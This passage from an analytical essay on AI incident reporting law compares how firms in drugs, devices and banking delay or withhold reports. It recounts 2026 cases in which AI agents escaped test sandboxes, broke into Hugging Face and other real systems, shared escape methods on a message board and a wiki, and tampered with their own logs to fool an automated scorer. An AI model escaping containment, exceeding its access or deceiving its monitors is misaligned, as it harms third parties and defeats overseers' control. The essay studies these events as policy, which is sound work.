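| 2 | 11% | 25% | 73% | −0.01 |
| 2.5 | 14% | 32% | 91% | +0.12 |

The safest reward in this example is about 1.03, and above about 2.06 the warnings do more harm than good. A modest subsidy can still help when A would bear little of the harm from an accident, because A would otherwise warn too rarely, but the best subsidy is zero if A's own stake is large enough.

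A confidential channel to defenders works much better. Suppose it reaches fewer of them, so that precautions lower the risk by 2 points instead of 3, and using it lowers A's reward from 2 to 1.75. B then accelerates after only 12.5% of public warnings, down from 73%. Both types report more often, and the overall cut in accident risk grows from 0.01 to 0.83 points. Some advanced laboratories move to the confidential channel, but B still believes a public warning has a 0.5 probability of coming from an advanced laboratory. If that probability were lower, B would stop accelerating, and no laboratory would accept the confidential channel's smaller reward.

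These results rest on different assumptions. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose more when a rival accelerates. This pattern would reverse if A's lead were so large that B would give up on learning of it. B's belief stays fixed only because B has a single threshold for accelerating. If rivals have different costs that A doesn't know, each rival makes a definite choice, A faces a probability of acceleration, and the belief rises slightly with the reward. The reassuring result about unrewarded warnings fails if A's warning protects its own customers while the acceleration endangers people whose losses A doesn't bear. The result about the confidential channel assumes that the channel doesn't leak.

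AI laboratories may speed up when they think they are behind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It had begun the effort a week earlier, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two comparable problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI was responding to news of progress, not to a safety warning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in a race game, but the game was short, each player's risk affected only that player, and the finding came from exploratory analysis.

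Secrecy does not always slow a race, either. Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that race through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common rule on research would stretch that period to 69 months. In the model, the laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Ding's warning differs from full publication because it gives B a reason to hurry but not the means to catch up.

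### When rivals suspect exaggeration

In Ding's model, B never doubts the hazard. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, drops this assumption. Two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other laboratory, which may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk.

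The paper finds that the laboratories can become trapped into setting their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to lead to joint action. A laboratory that selects evidence to make a danger look more severe can also undermine trust in what it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself, but by then the rival may also be close to having the dangerous capability.

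Suspicion is reasonable because a developer can benefit from exaggerating its model's dangers. A warning that persuades a rival to slow down helps the developer compete, and a customer may assume that a dangerous model is a powerful one. With a regulator, the developer may be tempted to understate the dangers instead, since a frightening report may bring restrictions. Publishing one document for everyone limits both temptations a little, because a developer can't easily tell customers that its model outperforms expert hackers while telling officials that it is harmless.

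### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others would use it to secure their software, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

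The announcement can be read as a sincere warning, because it gave defenders a head start and Anthropic temporarily gave up general sales of its best model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) described it as in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, but expressed reservations about what the public had been given.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos can also be read as an advertisement. It reported that the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks, and listed the prices participants would pay once the credits ran out. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive made that accusation on a podcast. As the head of a competitor, Altman had an interest in playing down the model. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog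 flyingpenguin, makes the more specific complaint that the claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities appeared in the launch posts but nowhere in the 244-page system card, whose cybersecurity section gave no count.

Later evidence supports much of the capability claim. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up over previous frontier models. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had told software maintainers about 5,087 vulnerabilities, and they had patched 629. But the figures include findings by other Claude models, Anthropic hired the firms itself, and it sent about 3,200 of the reports to maintainers without having the firms check them.

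None of this settles the motive. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even warnings of extinction can help sell AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders believe what they say about AI in general, but it doesn't show that a particular announcement was free of salesmanship. A true warning can also bring in customers. In Ding's model, the size of the reward matters more than the motive. If publicity was worth a lot to Anthropic, its willingness to warn is weaker evidence that the warning reduced risk on balance.

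Ding opens with this case but acknowledges that it fits imperfectly, because Anthropic published benchmark results and rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme a week later. That programme had been running since February, so it is unclear from the public record whether the announcement prompted the expansion. Giving more defenders access is also different from speeding up research.

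### Dangerous details and commercial secrets

Anthropic had good reason to withhold most of the technical details, because publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. They conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the withheld documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't been altered. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the contents are true.

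This kind of secrecy should end once the danger has passed. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document when the disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after telling the affected party. The people who can fix the problem also hear about it early. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. In June, the company told the designers of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, about an attack, and it coordinated the later public release.

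A commercial secret, such as a training method, has no comparable expiry date, because it stays valuable for as long as rivals lack it. That can be a legitimate reason to withhold it from rivals, but is a poor one for withholding it from a regulator who can protect it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers give details of training and deployment only to governments, but share risks, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and other developers too. A developer would receive this shared information only if it contributed its own.

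Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions safely can also make it a better product, so a developer that leaves the technique out of a report can say it is protecting either the public or its business. The American state laws permit redactions for either reason, so the justification they require is important.

### What rivals' attention means for AI reporting

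If developers fear their rivals' reactions, they should be more willing to report a danger confidentially than to publish it. California's incident reports go to officials in confidence, so fear of competitors is a weaker excuse for not filing one. But there are so few frontier developers that a rival might guess which one was behind an entry in the anonymised yearly summary. Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't see whether confidentiality has produced more reports. Aviation also uses confidential reporting, though largely to protect people from punishment.

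Ding's model is also an argument against legally requiring laboratories to publish every warning. If every laboratory in the worked example had to publish its dangerous findings, B would know that 70% of these findings came from advanced laboratories, so it would always accelerate. Each report would then raise accident risk by one percentage point. Requiring confidential reports instead would avoid this, but the public could not check them.

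System cards are public, so the theory predicts that developers will be most guarded in them about dangerous findings that reveal a lead. Anthropic advertised its lead and the danger together in the Mythos announcement, but this doesn't contradict the model, which predicts only that advanced laboratories will warn less often. One announcement can't test a prediction about frequency, and nobody outside the companies can count the warnings that developers withheld. Ding proposes comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation logs held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. The risk summaries that developers must give the states would not be enough for that comparison.

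## Deciding what counts as a reportable incident

Confidentiality may make a firm more willing to report an incident, but only if the firm accepts that the incident is reportable. In most industries, the firm itself decides whether an event meets the legal definition. A bank decides whether a payment looks suspicious, and an AI developer decides whether its model used deception. A firm can therefore obey the law, report nothing, and leave officials with no record of the events it considered and decided were not reportable.

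### Thresholds and how firms respond to them

Reporting thresholds usually depend on harm, size or type. A harm threshold might be one injury or $1 billion of damage. A size threshold exempts small firms or, in AI law, models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. A type threshold limits the duty to report to listed kinds of event, such as the theft of a model's weights. California's AI law uses all three.

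A firm near a reporting threshold can classify an event as below the threshold, or it can change its size or product to stay below it. Classifying the event takes little effort, especially when the definition uses words that call for judgement, such as "material" or "deceptive". Changing the firm's size or product takes more effort, but it leaves no doubtful decision for an investigator to question later.

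Vague definitions lower the expected penalty for not reporting. Suppose a firm thinks that officials would call an event reportable with probability p, that they would find out about it with probability d, and that the fine would be F. If the firm cares only about money, it reports when p × d × F is greater than the cost of reporting. With a fine of $1 million and an even chance of discovery, silence about a clear case (p = 1) has an expected cost of $500,000. For a doubtful case with p = 0.2, the expected cost is $100,000. A firm may also stay silent because its lawyers sincerely conclude that a doubtful event doesn't qualify.

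### Companies that stay below the line

American public companies face extra disclosure and governance rules once their public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, passes certain thresholds. In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimated the cost of complying with these rules by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of companies just below a threshold.

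CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains that companies would not bunch below a threshold if the rule it triggers cost them nothing. The more a rule costs, the more companies will keep their float down to escape it. The researchers measured the excess of companies below each threshold, then used a model in which a company weighs the cost of the rule against the cost of distorting its capital structure.

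This invented example shows how researchers can estimate a rule's cost from a count of companies. Suppose a rule applies to companies with a float of $100 million or more, and without it there would be ten companies for every $1 million of float. Researchers find 40 more companies than expected just below the threshold and 40 fewer just above it. At ten companies per $1 million, the missing companies would have had floats between $100 million and $104 million. A company that would have been at $104 million was only just willing to shrink, so complying must cost it about as much as cutting its float by $4 million. If that cut would cost the company $1.5 million, then complying with the rule would also cost it about $1.5 million.

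Ewens and colleagues found significant bunching of companies around three major thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, compliance costs were between 1.2% and 1.8% of market value for companies near these thresholds, and 4.3% for the median American public company. These figures include the cost of governance rules, so they overstate the cost of disclosure alone. They also depend on the researchers' assumptions about the cost of holding down a company's float, which is hard to observe.

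Bunching is evidence about a group of companies. It can't show which ones are below the line on purpose, because some would have been there anyway. The method would be little use for frontier AI because there are too few developers to reveal a pattern. The leading developers also earn far more than the $500 million that makes a developer "large" under the state laws, so they could not realistically get below it. They have more control over how they classify an event than over whether they count as large.

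### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and was running the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. No person directed the attack. An unreleased research model carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

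There were earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were leaving one another messages on an internal service by mid-May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before agents again reached the internet. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time.

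Hugging Face was the first to go public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model involved. The table shows how the rest became public.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Published news of the break-in and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
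| 20 July | OpenAI | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, after an internal alert the day before |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced publicly that its models had carried out the attack |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other tests |
| Late July | Hugging Face | Published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed |
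| 5 August | OpenAI | Described the agents' message board, and activity going back to May, at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published a 37-page company report and a 91-page outside analysis |

In July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. The August reports gave a different account. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI had asked to study the agents' behaviour, found that the agents could already produce answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers as earned. The agents also worked on altering the logs of their own actions. About 1,200 agents used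 the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's report also describes attempts to deceive the automated graders. The company says that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received.

The researchers who conducted the outside review agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and their review covered only a period ending on 13 July. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt matters for the legal question because the law treats deception differently if a test was designed to provoke it.

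### Applying the definition

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked whether the incident met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. They wrote in July, before the longer reports came out, and concluded that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report it.

The three categories that require actual harm are easy to rule out. The event seems to fit "loss of control", but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophic risk.

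That leaves the fourth category, deception. It applies only if the model deceived the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to elicit deception, and the incident involved materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models may have used deception, but they could not tell from the July accounts whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August reports make the case much stronger, because they show that the agents tried to alter records of their own behaviour and forged administrator credentials to get into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI could argue that fooling an automated scorer is cheating on a test, and that its monitoring still worked. But the scorer was part of OpenAI's testing process, and the definition refers to the use of deceptive techniques without clearly requiring them to succeed.

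Commentators disagree about the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, which fits the wording better. The exception covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. Some of the earlier activity also took place during training, outside any evaluation.

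The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident fell far short of mass injury or huge property damage, and that most improvements in AI capability raise the possible harm to some degree. OpenAI could also point out that the main model was a prototype it never meant to release. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

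On the other hand, the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control. This incident involved both and fell short of the definition only in scale. OpenAI called it "unprecedented". An event can demonstrate a greater risk of disaster without being a disaster. Otherwise, this category would add little to the categories that require harm.

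Arnold and Llerena's conclusion still holds, but on narrower grounds than in July. The evidence of deception is now fairly strong, and the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The argument against reporting now depends mostly on the words "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the August reports described the tampering with logs, and his statement was not a court ruling. It still gives other developers a good reason to classify similar events the same way.

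The timing shows a flaw in the definition. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before it published the results of its investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report only after it has determined that a model was deceptive or a risk has grown, when officials need the reports to find that out. Europe's code avoids part of this problem by listing serious cybersecurity breaches as a type of incident, and OpenAI did report the break-in in Europe.

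Even if California's law had applied, the required report could have been a few lines long, and OpenAI's public statement on 21 July already contained more. Officials lost little information because of the narrow definition in this case, but they could lose much more when a developer publishes nothing.

### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of narrow rules worry about laws that try to cover everything. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the state for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, which it says leaves room for experimentation. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable.

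There are sound practical reasons not to require a report every time a model cheats on a test. Models cheat often, so such a rule could produce thousands of reports that a small state office has no time to read. Engineers would have to write some of them while still trying to contain a problem. A firm that fears punishment for leaving something out may also report far too much, as banks do.

Arnold and Llerena reply that developers have to include so little in current reports that a wider definition would add little to their work. They would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. For events that aren't urgent, a developer could send a short notice first and details later, or cover them in a periodic report.

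Their answer on cost is convincing, but part of their proposal would leave developers with as much discretion as they have now. They suggest that reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change the government's or public's understanding of risk, which the developer would still have to judge. A rule based on whether a model had entered another organisation's systems without permission would leave less to argue about, and would have covered the Hugging Face break-in on the first day.

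SB 53 did not clearly cover OpenAI's own incident, and the company has since asked for changes to the law. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that on 22 August the company wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

### Which models the laws cover

The legal analysis so far assumes that the models in the incident exceeded the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, which the state laws also count.

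On those figures, most of the year's Claude models do not count as frontier models in California, New York or Illinois, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one. An incident that involves only such a model also can't be a critical safety incident, however many people it harms, because every category of critical safety incident must involve a frontier model.

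Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since training one model above the threshold is enough. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to the LessWrong post that the largest ones could still have exceeded the threshold. In that case, Anthropic would still need a safety framework and have to report critical safety incidents involving those larger models.

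The European threshold is ten times lower. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models as well. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European incident rules but none of the American ones. Knowing that a model used less than 10²⁶ operations doesn't show whether it exceeds the European threshold.

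These figures don't suggest that Anthropic sized its training to avoid the law. Computing power is expensive, so any developer has reason to use less of it. A company trying to stay under a threshold would also tend to stop just short of it, as the bunched companies in the study by Ewens and colleagues did, but Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

A more basic weakness is that the threshold stays fixed while training methods improve. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, and the state laws would not cover it.

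Nesov had also guessed that an earlier group of Claude models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and revised that estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. Even informed outsiders can be wrong about which models the law covers, so when a developer files nothing about a model, outsiders may not know whether the developer had to file.

A lower compute threshold would cover more models and more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs because it could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He says the threshold is about 100 times below the level of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). By Kaplan's figures, most of the 2026 Claude models are less than ten times above it. The threshold could still burden smaller firms, but a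 law can exempt them by revenue, as the state laws partly do.

A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed helping to set limits on the pace of development using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A reporting law that relied on it could miss the training that made a model dangerous. California's threshold could be revised, since the Department of Technology may advise legislators on which developers the law should cover, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

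### Few filings and many incidents

Because the definitions are so narrow, California should receive very few incident reports even if every developer is honest, and most of those should concern disasters that officials have already heard about. The public record fits this so far. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's and Meta's later disclosures that models had entered outside systems, or OpenAI's wiki episode. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The state's first yearly summary, due in 2027, may help clarify this.

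OpenAI's public statement is harder to explain if developers disclose only what the law requires. The company told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, so this disclosure is weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that left no trace outside the company. The warning signs from May and June, which were mostly internal, became public only in August, though OpenAI may not have understood them earlier.

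In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) studied 18 incidents from 2026. They cautioned that their evidence included only what organisations had disclosed, so it could not show how often such behaviour occurs. Developers that have published nothing could have had similar incidents.

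## Withholding and delaying required reports

A firm can accept that an event is reportable and still send the report late or never send it. Until a report arrives, officials can't tell whether the firm is delaying or withholding it, so studies of late reporting cover only the reports that eventually arrived.

### What a firm gains by waiting

A firm can benefit from delaying a report even when it expects the facts to come out eventually. A drug maker keeps its sales until the regulator adds a warning to the label. An AI developer can release its next model before customers and officials learn what the last one did. If the firm can choose the day, it can publish late on a Friday or in a week of bigger news. It can also wait until competitors have admitted to similar problems, so that people blame the industry more than the company.

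Suppose a product earns a firm m per month that it would lose once the report came out. Each month there is a probability h that someone else reveals the problem first, which would cost the firm an extra amount P in penalties, lawsuits and lost trust. Waiting another month is profitable if

m > h × P.

With m = $4 million and P = $50 million, the firm gains by waiting as long as h, the monthly chance of exposure, is below 8%. That chance may be far lower for a problem that only the firm's own engineers can see, and far higher for one that left traces on another company's servers. When competitors admit to similar problems, the news becomes less shocking, which lowers P, but h rises because journalists start questioning the firms that have said nothing.

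Once the deadline has passed, a fixed fine gives a firm little reason to report sooner. A firm that is already late may never report, because reporting on day 40 would admit to breaking a 15-day rule, and a firm that stays silent is fined only if someone finds out.

Firms also report late for innocent reasons. They may not have noticed the event, may still be investigating it, may need to warn a victim first, or may not think any rule applies. It helps to separate the time a firm takes to discover an event from the time it then takes to report it, because late detection can explain only the first.

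### Late reports about drugs

Drug makers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of hearing about it. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined how often they met this deadline. According to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), the study covered more than 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014. About 90% arrived on time. Of the roughly 160,000 that were late, almost 40,000 took longer than six months.

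Companies submitted reports late more often when the patient had died: about 12% of reports of deaths missed the deadline, compared with about 9% of other reports. The relative gap was larger for long delays. Nearly 6% of reports of deaths took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of other reports.

One would expect this pattern from strategic firms, because deaths are especially likely to lead to a new warning or a ban. A death may also take longer to investigate. But the researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months, since the FDA wants the raw report and doesn't ask the company to judge whether the drug was responsible. The company can send what it learns later as a follow-up. Marinovic concluded that either the rules were unreasonable or enforcement was weak. An industry-wide pattern can't show that any one company held a report back on purpose.

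The true share of late reports is probably higher, because the researchers had to rely on the dates that companies gave. A company can make a late report look on time by recording a later date of receipt. It can also avoid the 15-day deadline by downgrading an event to less than "serious". Andrews notes that the FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices.

Some of the delay in reporting occurs before the company learns of the reaction. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measures the time from the start of a reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report. For three drugs with known reactions, the medians ranged from 99 to 126 days. For three drugs with unknown reactions, they ranged from 173 to 328 days, then fell to between 16 and 87 days after the FDA issued an advisory. Doctors and patients probably recognised the reactions sooner once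 they knew what to look for. Delay at this stage can't explain the late reports that Ma and colleagues found, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company learns of the reaction.

In other cases, companies kept information from the FDA altogether. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* describes three manufacturers that paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. It also describes how lawyers in 2010 discovered a manufacturer's 1993 report that linked gadodiamide, a dye used in medical scans, to systemic fibrosis in mice. The study selected drugs with very serious reactions, so it can't show how common such withholding is.

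### Late reports about medical devices

Device makers normally have 30 days to report a death, injury or malfunction. In a 2025 BMJ study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The rest had missing or invalid dates.

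BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports outside the deadline includes 685,094 of these undated ones. About 600,000 reports, 16% of those with usable dates, were demonstrably late.

The table shows how lateness varied with the type of event. The percentages use all reports of each type, including the undated ones.

| Event | Reports | Demonstrably late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
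| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Device makers' reports of deaths were late less often than their reports of malfunctions, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. So the device data give only mixed support to the idea that firms hold back their worst news longest. MedTech Dive reports that patient deaths are often misclassified in the database as injuries or malfunctions, which adds to the uncertainty.

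Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the averages may reflect events at a handful of companies. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the manufacturers with the most late reports. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that BD had not held back customers' complaints but, after an inspection in March 2020, had reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported what it found. If so, BD had some of the facts for up to two years without recognising that it had to report them.

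Late detection is a less convincing defence for Philips, which recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before notifying the FDA.

### JPMorgan and the "London Whale"

Bank supervisors can question a bank without waiting for a report, but JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 suggest that asking is not always enough. The bank lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives trades in London, which the press called the "London Whale" because of their size.

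A US Senate subcommittee investigation published in March 2013 found that JPMorgan Chase had withheld key information from its main regulator, sometimes at the behest of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon (Treasury & Risk, 2013). Managers also manipulated internal risk models, pressed traders to overvalue their positions, and described high-risk trading as hedging (trading to offset other risks).

Traders with a losing position have an extra reason to wait, because prices may recover and leave them with nothing to report. In this case the losses grew. The supervisor relied partly on the bank's own figures to judge the danger, so the false valuations hid the problem better than silence would have.

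The investigators blamed poor oversight as well as concealment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades* (2013), they found that executives had failed to catch the bets despite numerous red flags. They also criticised the regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly.

### Four AI developers with similar news

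In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests run by the same outside company, Irregular. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test computers were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected.

The timeline also includes three sets of OpenAI incidents from outside Irregular's tests: the Hugging Face break-in, the agents' posts on the German wiki, and six cases the company published together in September.

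| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system without permission |
| April | The earliest of three more Anthropic incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 24 May | OpenAI's agents first succeed in posting on a German-language wiki |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network browse the wiki; the agents' posts stop the next day |
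| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents |
| By 5 August | OpenAI publishes its incident in Irregular's tests |
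| August | Meta's incident becomes public |
| 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters reveal the wiki incident; OpenAI confirms it the next day |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025 |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents after The Wall Street Journal reports them |

Firms rarely hold such similar news at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July. Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says instead that it found the incidents itself and then told Irregular. The two accounts are compatible if Irregular then alerted the other developers.

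Anthropic disclosed its three incidents six days after finding them, although the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. It also had something to gain by publishing early. OpenAI had just announced a break-in, and Anthropic used its post to list several ways its own incidents differed and to describe them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

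OpenAI took at most about two weeks to report the incident, in a post that also covered another from the British government's own tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who was collecting such cases on a blog, introduced the post with "And another one" and created a tag for them. OpenAI had already taken the blame for the Hugging Face break-in, so a further admission may have done it less harm.

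Google waited longest to disclose its incidents. It learned of them at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them about seven weeks later, on a Friday, in response to a newspaper, so it didn't pick the day to bury the news.

Google's incidents may have seemed less serious. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, but stopped once it realised that the companies were real. Anthropic had more serious incidents to report. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and kept going after recognising that the system was probably real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that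 ran on 15 real systems.

Google had also contacted the affected companies, and no American law clearly required it to tell the public. European rules may have required a confidential report, which outsiders would not see. So the evidence shows that Google chose not to publish, but it doesn't show that Google broke a reporting rule or feared the reaction.

Google gained little protection by waiting for others to disclose first. Its silence was itself reported when Sabin described it as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a breach of this kind. The staggered announcements also made it harder to see what had gone wrong. Constantin points out that people had spent months discussing a series of separate breakouts when much of the problem was one misconfigured test environment.

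### The wiki incident

OpenAI's agents used the dormant wiki as a message board. They shared answers to timed web-search tasks and ways to escape their sandboxes, under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later rebuilt them from the site's edit history.

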